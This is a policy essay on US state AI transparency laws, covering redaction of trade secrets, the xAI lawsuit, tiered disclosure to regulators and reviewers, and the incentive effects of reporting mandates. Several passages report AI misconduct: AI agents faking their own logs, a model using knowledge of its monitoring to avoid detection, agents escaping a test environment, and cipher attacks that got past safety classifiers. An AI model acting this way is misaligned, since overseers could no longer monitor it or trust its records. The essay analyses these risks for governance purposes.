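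The second remedy is review by the Attorney General. The developer would submit its redactions and its reasons for them, and the Attorney General would check them against the legal standard. If the Attorney General objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to tell the public what it needed to know, and would then publish a revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

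In the example of the failed test, this process could lead to a sensible compromise in which the developer publishes the number of attempts, the number of successes and the skill of the testers, but keeps its search method secret. Readers would learn that the safeguards failed 5 percent of the time against trained staff, but competitors would learn little about how to find the weaknesses.

None of the three states enacted either remedy. The final laws are weaker than the drafts in one respect. Hattingh had counted on attorneys general outside California being able to request unredacted documents, but New York dropped that power and Illinois in effect replaced it with access for the auditor. Hattingh had doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to decide disputed claims of secrecy. Still, an auditor who reads the originals should at least catch the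 crudest abuses, such as a redaction that hides only a bad result.

The word "necessary" in the enacted laws also helps a little, because a developer can't lawfully redact something merely because it considers the redaction necessary. A court that reviewed the passage could disagree, but courts will probably seldom review redactions.

### The developers' reply

Developers have made the trade secret argument most forcefully against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. xAI has sued to block it. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies develop and train their models.

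The best argument for letting developers decide what to redact is that publication is irreversible. A developer can later publish a passage that an official wrongly let it redact, but if an official wrongly forces publication, every competitor can read the secret immediately, including foreign ones that may never publish anything comparable. An official who knows less about the technology than the developer does could easily underestimate what a passage reveals.

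Industry groups also distrust the judgments that a review would require. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the Illinois audits would have private actors make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. By then, the legislature had added protocols to protect proprietary information. The objection would also apply with some force to Hattingh's exception, because two careful officials could disagree about what keeps the public "reasonably" informed.

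His review procedure partly addresses this, since the developer gets a hearing before anything is published. The exception also would not apply to secrets that readers don't need. But a developer planning its research would still struggle to predict which secrets an attorney general might later consider essential, and that uncertainty could discourage it from building an expensive new test.

### When disclosure takes property

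The Constitution limits a state's power to override claims of secrecy. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Publishing a secret destroys its value, so a law that forces a company to publish one may amount to a taking. Whether it does depends heavily on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

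Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to register them for sale. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Congress then changed the law to let the agency publish health and safety data. The Court held that publishing trade secrets submitted under the earlier guarantee could be a taking. Publishing data submitted after the change was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to submit the data in return for permission to sell its products. The Court let the law stand because Monsanto could seek compensation from the government afterward, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of it.

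A federal appeals court went further in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of their products and allowed the state to publish them if doing so could reduce risks to public health. Although the state had never promised secrecy, the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. The court invalidated the Massachusetts law.

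Under these cases, the timing of a disclosure rule matters. Suppose a developer redacts its testing method in 2026, as SB 53 permits, and in 2029 California orders it to publish the redacted passage. The developer would argue that it invested in the method while the law let it keep such methods secret. Its claim would be weaker than Monsanto's, since SB 53 permits redaction without promising that the permission will last, but Philip Morris won without any promise. A developer that built its method after the law changed would have a much weaker case.

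Hattingh therefore wanted the public-interest exception in the first statutes, before companies got used to secrecy. He found it ironic that the drafts might encourage companies to expect secrecy, because the report behind one draft had cited the tobacco industry's lack of transparency as a mistake to avoid. California's law has allowed redaction without the exception since it took effect on January 1, 2026. Each further year without it probably strengthens the developers' position somewhat.

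But a right to redact makes a transparency law easier to defend in court now. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims, though it concedes that they may undercut transparency. A company can hardly claim that SB 53 makes it publish a trade secret when the statute expressly lets it withhold one. Including that right may, however, have made it harder for California's legislature to pass a stricter law later.

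A state can reduce that price by offering something in return. The Supreme Court accepted the later disclosures in *Monsanto* because the company received a registration in return for its data, and Hattingh suggests that a state could trade registration or a safe harbor for disclosure. From January 1, 2027, New York will bar large frontier developers from operating there unless they file a statement of ownership and contacts. If the state later required a fuller safety framework as part of that filing, it could argue that developers had accepted the terms by doing business there. However, permission to enter a market may be too basic to count as a benefit.

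### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test of these arguments in an AI case concerns AB 2013, which, unlike SB 53, has no express right to redact. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that addresses 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. The law covers models released since 2022, more than two years before Newsom signed it. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen a takings claim, since developers of the older models had no notice of the duty.

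xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. A day later it published a brief disclosure of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets, while maintaining that full compliance would.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. He agreed that xAI had standing to sue, because it plainly didn't want to disclose any more information and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

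The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its secrets too generally. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. It never alleged that its own were unique, meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

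OpenAI and Anthropic made xAI's claim of harm harder to believe by posting their own disclosures without going to court. Before the ruling, Sokhansanj pointed out that if California accepted those rather general statements, xAI would have to explain why the same level of detail would hurt it more than its rivals.

The ruling gives some support to Hattingh's second objection. xAI had a strong incentive to describe its secrets persuasively, and its first attempt still didn't satisfy a judge. Under SB 53, a developer could have redacted the same information with one sentence of explanation. But Bernal decided only that xAI hadn't yet proved its case, and the company may do better with specific evidence.

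He also rejected the vagueness claim for now. He reasoned that the phrase "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but the law follows it with a precise list of topics. xAI had objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but the company used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

### Compelled speech

xAI came closest to winning on the First Amendment. The government generally can't force people to say things, but courts give it more room when the speech is commercial. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, a law that makes a company communicate directly with the public normally has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, unless it regulates commercial speech.

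Bernal found that AB 2013 probably does. In the passages reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasons that the summaries help people choose between AI models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. xAI said that California was trying to influence the political views in its models' output, but the judge saw no evidence of this in the statute.

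He then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The more lenient one, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets a state require factual and uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome. The stricter one, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal chose *Central Hudson*, mainly because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He thought xAI was unlikely to win even under this stricter test, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could have asked for less.

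xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California filed its response on July 15, 2026, listed by the Knight Institute as *Appellee's Response* (2026), and outside groups supporting the state followed a week later. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech at Columbia University, urged the court to apply a more relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about products. Its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), then listed the briefing as still under way.

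Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that AB 2013 is "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison works well against the free-speech claim, since courts have long allowed such labels. It is less helpful against the takings claim, because Philip Morris succeeded in keeping a detailed list of ingredients secret. California's better answer to the takings claim is that a high-level summary reveals much less to competitors than a recipe would.

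The group also expects the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to affect other AI transparency laws. SB 53 might be harder to defend as a regulation of commercial speech, because a safety framework describes dangers to the public, including from models that nobody can buy, and so does less to help customers choose a product. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation, because it didn't consider those reports commercial speech. A developer might argue that SB 53 likewise makes it publish opinions on a disputed subject. California could reply that the statute defines catastrophic risk and mostly requires factual descriptions of the developer's own procedures.

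Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public and distinguished it from a duty to report to the government. SB 53's requirements to send confidential summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are duties of the second kind, so they should be easier to defend than its requirement to publish a framework. They also raise less of a takings problem, because a trade secret that only a few officials can read may keep most of its commercial value.

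### What redaction leaves for the reader

Published AI documents seem to leave out more through general wording than through redaction. Sokhansanj describes the AB 2013 disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, OpenAI's particularly so. A safety framework leaves even more to the developer's discretion, because SB 53 requires the developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject. Redaction is more useful in a detailed risk report, where removing a few passages lets the developer publish the rest. Anthropic did this in October 2025 with a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Readers of a redacted report can at least see where something is missing and ask about it.

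Companies can redact the most informative part of the standardized crash reports they file on automated vehicles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency publishes the reports as a table, but a company may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Through 2025, Tesla claimed confidentiality for its narratives, while Waymo let the agency publish its narratives.

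The difference matters because the remaining columns rarely explain a crash. The table may show a collision with a passenger car and a minor injury whether another driver hit a stationary robotaxi from behind or the robotaxi ran a red light. Readers can tell these apart in Waymo's reports but not in Tesla's, so they can't fairly compare the two companies' safety by counting crashes. Waymo's willingness to publish also casts some doubt on the idea that crash narratives in general are valuable secrets, although a particular one might reveal something about how a company's software works.

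The crash-reporting order still protects the public better than SB 53 does. The regulator receives the unredacted narrative and can refuse a claim of confidentiality. Companies also can't withhold the date or place of a crash or the severity of injuries. California could adopt a similar ban on withholding certain facts without reviewing every redaction. Hattingh suggests that a statute might name categories of information that developers must always disclose. For a safety test, these could be the number of attempts, the number of successes, and whether outsiders took part. The developer in the example would then have to publish the figures 200 and 10 but could still keep its search method secret.

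## Security-sensitive information and who may see it

California, New York and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets and descriptions of how to get past a model's safeguards under the same clause, although the two kinds of information differ in who could misuse them and for how long. A leaked trade secret costs its owner money, whereas a leaked description of how to get past safeguards may lead to other people being hurt.

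### Competitors and attackers

A competitor trying to build a similar model sooner would want to know how much computing power a developer uses, which training methods failed and when the next product is due. An attacker would be more interested in what harm the model could help with, which safeguards are weakest and how the developer protects the weights. Some information, such as the search method in the failed safety test, is useful to both. It would save a competitor months of work and lead an attacker straight to the weaknesses.

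Test results are usually less dangerous to publish than the material behind them. If a developer reports that its model completed 14 of 20 tasks in a test of biological knowledge, an attacker learns only that the model might be worth trying. The tasks and the model's correct answers could serve as instructions. A score on a hacking test reveals little, but a record of how the model broke into a widely used program may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. Publishing the tasks can also ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training and score well without the underlying ability.

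The level of detail matters just as much when a developer describes its own security. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its security standard did not extend to sophisticated insiders. This admission gives the public important information about the company's defenses without revealing the specific weak points a spy would need to find.

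The attacker could also be an AI model. A model that had read how its developer monitors it might use that knowledge to avoid detection. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs, which suggests that the risk is more than theoretical. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider this risk when deciding what to redact, though they think it is generally easier to control what a model reads than what a person reads.

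Commercial information usually stops being sensitive when the product goes on sale or rivals catch up. A software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix. But knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen doesn't expire, so publishing it six months late only delays the harm.

A developer has a strong incentive to guard its commercial secrets, but it bears only part of the harm from a security leak. It might therefore publish too much security-sensitive information, perhaps to impress customers with its testing. It might also claim a security risk that doesn't exist to hide an embarrassing result, just as it might make a weak trade secret claim.

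### How tiered disclosure works

Tiered disclosure lets a developer show a passage to some audiences and withhold it from others. The developer first writes one full account of its assessment. For each passage, it asks who could misuse the information and who needs it to make a decision. It then prepares a shorter version for each audience and states what it has left out. It also names a date or event, such as a product launch or a software fix, after which a wider audience may read what was left out.

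Customers can respond to what a developer publishes by choosing another product, researchers by criticizing the method, and voters by asking for a stricter law, but none of them can demand more information. A regulator can compare reports from several developers, warn other agencies and refer a suspected violation to the Attorney General, but it may not have the staff to repeat a test. An outside reviewer can repeat the test and judge whether the developer's summary is fair, but it can't punish anyone, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from explaining its conclusions publicly.

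Reviewers have already found weaknesses that publication would have exposed to attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reports that the testers found several ways around the filters, including attacks that disguised requests in ciphers, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

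A developer can give a reviewer this access without handing over copies. The Illinois General Assembly's law lets a developer require its auditor to read documents on the premises, limit the auditor's note-taking, and forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything.

### A model that crosses a threshold

Suppose a developer's safety framework sets a threshold for biological risk. A model crosses it if people without specialist training do much better at planning dangerous laboratory work with the model than with ordinary internet searches. A new model crosses the threshold while only the developer's own staff are using it. With invented figures, each audience might receive a sentence like one of these:

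- **The public:** "Our new model crossed our threshold for biological risk, so we have added the stronger safeguards our framework requires, and an outside body has reviewed our tests."
- **The regulator:** "Participants completed 46 percent of the tasks with the model and 21 percent without it; 3 of 400 attempts got past the new safeguards, all by one general technique that we expect to block within two weeks; and 60 employees can use a version without safeguards."
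- **The outside reviewer:** "At our offices you may read the tasks, the participants' answers and the records of the three successful attempts, and you may run your own tests on the model with and without its safeguards."

The public sentence shows that the developer followed its framework, but not how well the safeguards work. The developer could add most of the regulator's figures at little risk, since an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that 3 attempts in 400 succeeded. It should keep the general technique out of the public version at least until it has blocked that technique.

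The regulator's version is more informative, but an official can't tell from the percentages whether the tasks were hard enough to be a meaningful test. The reviewer can judge that, and the regulator needs to know if the reviewer concludes that the tasks were too easy. The confidentiality agreement should therefore let the reviewer speak to the regulator, even when the reviewer can't speak to the press.

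No state requires this much. California would receive only the developer's own summary of any assessment of internal use.

### Two proposals for internal models

Tiers matter most for models in internal use, because outsiders can't test them. In a 2026 workshop paper, Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research in Berkeley proposed a list of disclosures for these models. The list covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. They divide the information into four categories.

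| Category | Examples | Risk of disclosure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How the model relates to public ones; test scores; share of the company's internal computing | Reveals research strategy and coming products; may push rivals to go faster | Tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a short delay; publish normalized figures |
| **Usage** | Which tasks the model does; how long it works without human direction | Reveals how the company works; may attract criticism if staff supervise the model lightly | Publish a general summary; give details to trusted reviewers |
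| **Safety mitigations** | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards; scores on tests for misaligned behavior | Shows attackers or misaligned models where the safeguards are weak; may embarrass the company | Publish general or redacted accounts; send details through secure channels |
| **Governance** | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | May reveal poor internal controls; lets a firm excuse itself by pointing to worse rivals | Publish a summary; let reviewers keep their findings confidential |

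A normalized figure shows change without revealing the amounts behind it. Suppose internal models' share of a developer's internal computing rises from 12 to 30 percent between two quarters. The developer could set the first quarter at 100 and report the second as 250. Outsiders would see that the share had grown 2.5 times, but not the actual percentages. Rivals would still see the jump and might speed up their own research in response. Where that is a danger, Charnock and colleagues would give the figure only to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements.

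A useful distinction is between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. A developer can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without showing anyone how to defeat its monitoring, but it has to be more careful about disclosing how the monitoring works.

The distinction complicates their shortlist of four disclosures that they think bring large benefits at little risk. One covers which worrying behaviors a developer monitors and how it plans to respond. A general answer, such as "we watch for attempts to copy the weights", would do no harm, but an exact list would also show a misaligned model or a dishonest employee what the developer doesn't watch for. The other three cover how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safety measures apply to the internal models, and what proportion of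 changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last seems especially good, since readers would learn a lot about human control from one percentage but little about how to evade it.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can manage most of the risks of disclosure, largely because developers already publish similar information. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But the companies chose those disclosures, presumably because they considered them safe or flattering, so the examples are weaker evidence of what would happen if a law required the disclosures that companies now avoid. Charnock and colleagues also infer the companies' worries rather than quote them, and they leave out the staff time that disclosure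 would take.

Delaney and colleagues published the IAPS guide on April 27, 2026, and Charnock and colleagues cite it. The guide separates information about models that misbehave on their own from information about employees who misuse or steal them. For each threat, the developer would report whether the model or employee has the means to do damage, a motive to do it, and the opportunity despite access limits and monitoring. The regulator would receive a report as complete as reasonably possible, with a technical annex containing the prompts and scoring rules for each test.

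They would put everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because a description of how a company vets and watches its staff would help anyone who wants to get past those checks. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. Information about misbehaving models would be more suitable for a public summary.

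This gives a developer a clearer rule than the advice to summarize whatever is sensitive. For instance, Charnock and colleagues include the approximate number of employees with access in their example disclosures and suggest publishing governance information in summary form. Under the IAPS guide, the developer would give counts for each level of access only to the regulator. But the two threats overlap. A system that records everything a model does will also record what an employee does with it, so a public account of how the developer monitors its models could help a dishonest employee too.

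The proposals also differ in which models they cover. The IAPS guide focuses on internal systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for example because they are more capable or have fewer safeguards. The guide might not cover a released model that writes much of the code for its successor, but Charnock and colleagues would include that model because of the work it does. Including it seems right when the worry is sabotage of later models, since a released model could do that too.

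### Legal protection for submitted reports

People can normally ask a state agency for its records. California exempts incident reports, summaries on internal use and employees' reports of danger from its Public Records Act, under the provisions reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York exempts incident reports and summaries on internal use from its records law. Illinois exempts all three, as well as an auditor's notes and working papers if the state receives them. The agencies must also limit access among their own staff. In California and Illinois, only people with a "specific need to know" may read reports on internal use, while New York allows access to anyone "authorized to know" the information.

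New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error. In the New York State Senate's text, it covers reports on internal use made under the section on safety frameworks, but the duty to send them is in the next section. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, since the statute requires the office to collect these summaries confidentially, but a newspaper's lawyer could still argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

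New York will produce yearly incident reports starting in January 2028, and Illinois will do the same starting in January 2029. Like California's, these reports will be anonymized and aggregated. Both states also let their agencies include other information relevant to frontier model safety, so the agencies could describe in general terms what they have learned from the summaries on internal use. California's reporting provision mentions only incidents.

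Anonymity gives limited protection in such a small industry. If a law covers six developers and the yearly report lists one incident, each uninvolved developer can narrow the source to the other five, and a single news story may reveal which one it was. Aggregation would hide more if there were dozens of incidents, but the narrow definition of a critical safety incident makes that unlikely.

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* puts more duties on officials. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. California's and New York's reporting provisions do not require deletion. Deletion leaves less for a thief to take, but officials investigating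 an accident may want a report from two years earlier, so the rule's effect depends largely on how long they can claim to need one.

### The regulator as a target

In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney describe companies' internal models as a prime target for theft and sabotage, including by governments. A thief who can't get into a developer's systems might try the regulator's, which could hold descriptions of several companies' defenses.

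Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance per year of having its security description stolen, and an agency with copies of all five has the same chance of a break-in. If the risks are independent, the chance that a given developer's description is stolen rises from 2 percent to about 4 percent. The chance that a thief gets all five in the same year rises from about 3 in a billion to slightly over 2 percent. If the agency then gives copies to three other agencies with equally good security, the chance of theft for each developer rises to nearly 10 percent.

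What a regulator's files contain matters as much as how likely they are to be stolen. Files that are more useful to the regulator are generally also more attractive to thieves. California's files may contain little worth stealing, because developers can keep their summaries short and general. A breach at the EU's AI Office would expose more, since it receives unredacted model reports.

The simplest protection is to keep the most sensitive material out of government files. Officials could read it on the developer's premises, as Illinois auditors may have to, and take away only their conclusions. This would make it harder to compare two developers' defenses or to check next year's account against this year's. The separate annex in the IAPS guide is a reasonable compromise, because an agency could store it apart from the main report and let fewer people read it.

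### Sharing between agencies and countries

Arnold and Llerena make the opposite complaint, that some states keep reports on internal use from the officials who most need them. They argue that most of a report's cost comes from producing it, so a government that doesn't pass it on wastes the information. A summary might show that a model has become unexpectedly good at AI research, or has deceived its developer without causing a reportable incident. Such a report is "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The federal government would usually have to deal with a threat to national security, because states often lack the expertise, money and political standing to do so.

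The complaint fits Illinois and California but not New York. Illinois and California expressly let officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries on internal use, and access to those is restricted to people with a need to know. An agency might argue that a federal security official has such a need, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against relying on that argument. New York lets its office send both kinds of document to other government bodies, and the documents remain exempt from the state's records law.

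Developers will have to send New York much the same summaries from January 2027. The federal government could therefore get from New York the information that California has no clear authority to share, unless a developer's models fall outside New York's law. A federal agency would handle requests for the documents under the federal Freedom of Information Act. New York can't change that act, but the act has its own exemptions for trade secrets and classified information.

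Companies have good reason to fear leaks, since every transfer gives another group of people a copy. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they send an incident report elsewhere. New York's protection is weaker, since its office only "may consider" those risks. A developer that expects its summary to circulate widely could put less in it, which the state laws largely allow.

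Arnold and Llerena accept that sharing depends on keeping the information confidential. An agency could often inform officials and protect confidentiality by sharing a finding instead of the document. If a summary shows that an internal model can find serious flaws in common software, federal officials need to know about this capability and whom to call at the company, but they probably don't need the company's access rules.

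Sharing information with other countries raises the same problem. Article 78 lets the European Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators elsewhere under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may receive information that matters to American safety before any American agency does. They also want closer exchange with the UK's AI Security Institute. An agreement would take time to set up, and American companies might object if their own government learned about their models from the EU, though presumably they would object more if only a foreign government had the information.

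### What the public loses

Sending important details to officials can leave everyone else dependent on those officials. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly move disclosure "behind closed doors", and argues that private disclosure alone can't create trust and accountability. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 organizations document the effects of their models after release. The 13 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, but not xAI (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

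The review found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organizations had made "moderate" progress over the past year on reporting incidents and violations of their usage policies, while the rest had made only "limited" progress. Some companies voluntarily report security incidents, privately and publicly, which helps others detect threats sooner, but broader harms to users and society often go unreported.

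These findings show a gap in public information, but not that private reporting caused it. Companies might publish just as little if they reported nothing to regulators. The review also concerns the effects of released models, and information about those effects is mostly less sensitive than the results of a test of biological knowledge. This strengthens the objection in one way, because a company can hardly cite security as a reason to hide how often its model harms ordinary users.

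Public discussion can also be better at finding the right questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena credited much of the useful analysis to people outside government, including academics, online skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. These outsiders asked how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received and whether there had been earlier warnings. If OpenAI had told only a state agency, a few officials would have had to think of these questions themselves.

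Publishing more information is of limited use unless someone has decided who it is for. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) studied the first reports under the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a G7-backed scheme in which organizations describe how they reduce the risks of advanced AI. They found that preparing the reports was valuable to the companies, but that the framework's flexibility made the reports hard to compare and left their purpose, audience and use uncertain.

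A regulator could help the public judge its oversight without releasing sensitive information. It could publish which developers had filed a summary each quarter, what subjects the summaries covered and whether it had asked any questions in response. A list of filings would have partly settled the doubts raised at California's August hearing about whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York will do part of this in 2027, when its office must publish the names of the large developers that have filed statements of ownership and contacts. The list will show which companies accept that the law covers them, but not whether they have sent the state anything about their internal models.

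## How reporting duties can weaken risk assessment

If the law makes a developer disclose the problems it finds but doesn't make it look for any, every test has an added disadvantage for the developer, because it must report a bad result. Arnold and Llerena see this problem in AI laws that tie reporting to a risk assessment without setting minimum requirements for the assessment. Such laws give companies an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously.

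### Four ways to avoid bad news

In the safeguards test, 10 of 200 attempts succeeded. A developer that would rather not report such a result could skip the test, and then nobody would know about the weakness. It could also run a weaker test, by making only 20 attempts or by using testers with no experience of getting past safeguards.

Or the company could run the full test and describe the results vaguely, for example by saying that the safeguards "performed well overall". The engineers would know about the 10 successes and could fix the causes, but readers would learn almost nothing. The testers could also tell their manager about the successes in a meeting and leave the number out of any document. Fear of lawsuits gives a company another reason to do this.

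Weak testing may mislead readers more than no testing, because it produces a clean result that they can mistake for evidence of safety. Avoiding written discussion hurts the developer as well as the public. An engineer who joins a year later can't look up which attacks worked, and a manager who has heard only a summary may approve a release they would have stopped if they had seen the figures.

A law that specifies the contents of a report can make the report less vague, but it does not help if the developer never ran the test. Record-keeping duties, such as SB 53's duty to keep the originals of redacted passages, help only if the testers put their findings in writing.

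### When a test stops paying for itself

Suppose a rigorous test costs $4 million and finds a serious flaw with probability 0.2, while a weak test costs $1 million and finds it with probability 0.05. Finding the flaw early is worth $50 million to the developer, because fixing it before release is much cheaper than fixing it after an accident. If the developer may keep the result to itself, the rigorous test has an expected net value of 0.2 × 50 − 4 = $6 million and the weak one 0.05 × 50 − 1 = $1.5 million, so the developer will choose the rigorous test.

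If the law requires disclosure, and disclosing the flaw costs the developer $40 million in lost sales and delays, finding the flaw is worth only $10 million. On average, the rigorous test then loses $2 million and the weak test loses $500,000, so the developer does best to run neither. The law produces no disclosures, and a flaw that the developer would have quietly fixed stays in the model.

| Rule (average result for the developer, in millions of dollars) | Rigorous test | Weak test | No test |
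|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may stay silent | **+6** | +1.5 | 0 |
| Developer must disclose a flaw, at a cost of 40 | −2 | −0.5 | **0** |
| Same, with an expected penalty of 5 for not testing | −2 | **−0.5** | −5 |
| Same, with the penalty also applying to a test below a minimum standard | **−2** | −5.5 | −5 |

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. An expected penalty of $5 million is enough to make the developer test, but the weak test is the cheapest way to avoid the penalty, and it detects only a quarter of what the rigorous test would. The rigorous test becomes the developer's best choice only if there is a minimum standard that the weak test fails.

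In this example, the mandate does no damage if disclosure costs less than $30 million. Both tests cost $20 million for each flaw they can be expected to find, and below that threshold a discovery is worth more than $20 million to the developer, so testing pays. A legislature could therefore lower the cost of disclosure and leave penalties unchanged. If a use limit cut that cost from $40 million to $25 million, the rigorous test would again be worth running, with an average gain of $1 million.

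These figures cover only the developer's gains and losses. Anyone else the flaw might hurt would want the rigorous test even when it loses the developer money.

### What the economic models found

The example also assumes that nobody thinks worse of the developer for a missing test. Economic models in which customers draw conclusions from a company's silence give more mixed results.

Matthews and Postlewaite found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, which they considered a paradox. If disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect a silent developer of hiding a low safety score, as in the unraveling argument, so it does better to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory and everyone obeys, customers can tell that a silent developer has no score, and they assume its safety is average. A developer content with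 that assumption has no need to test.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review by Dranove and Jin (2010), groups this model with others in which testing is costly, but two later papers describe its testing as free. If testing is free, the result is more striking, because the seller isn't avoiding any expense. Dranove and Jin give the hypothetical example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

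Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that can make a thing more valuable from information that only reveals its value in advance. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information. A seller who may hide bad news will pay for a test in the hope of good news to advertise, even if the test does nothing except raise the price. A mandate discourages some of that testing, and in Shavell's model this makes it desirable to require disclosure from sellers. Buyers, by contrast, may not gather useful information unless they have the right to stay silent about it.

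Shavell's result for sellers depends on some strong assumptions, including that the buyer and seller know equally little before the investigation. Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, notes that the model also assumes the informed party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the buyer always values the good more than the seller does. When Schweizer let both sides bargain, the party that paid for the information had to share the benefit, so it usually gathered too little under a mandate. Voluntary disclosure did better than a mandate if the information concerned that party's own value from the deal, but worse if it concerned the other side's. A developer learns a good deal from a safety test about what its model is worth to customers, so Schweizer's argument gives the mandate some support here.

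Dropping the assumption that both parties are equally ignorant matters more for AI. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects there is water under the foundations. If owners who hire a surveyor must show buyers the report, and buyers could use it to repair the damage, the owners with the most reason to worry are the ones who don't hire a surveyor. They would rather buyers think their houses are ordinary. A developer whose engineers already suspect a weakness is in much the same position.

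Mandatory disclosure is still better than voluntary disclosure in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model. Voluntary disclosure can be better once they add complications, such as letting the seller invest in the property before the sale, which resembles a developer fixing an AI model before release. They also consider an intermediate rule that requires disclosure only after the contract is signed, which gives the seller a stronger incentive to investigate than ordinary mandatory disclosure does. Delayed publication might similarly strengthen AI developers' incentive to assess risk, but people already using the AI model would learn of the risk late.

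*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) contains the model closest to safety reporting. In its model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, and customers buy less of a product they think is harmful. Customers can't see whether a firm has tested, but the state can find out at least some of the time because it can compel testimony.

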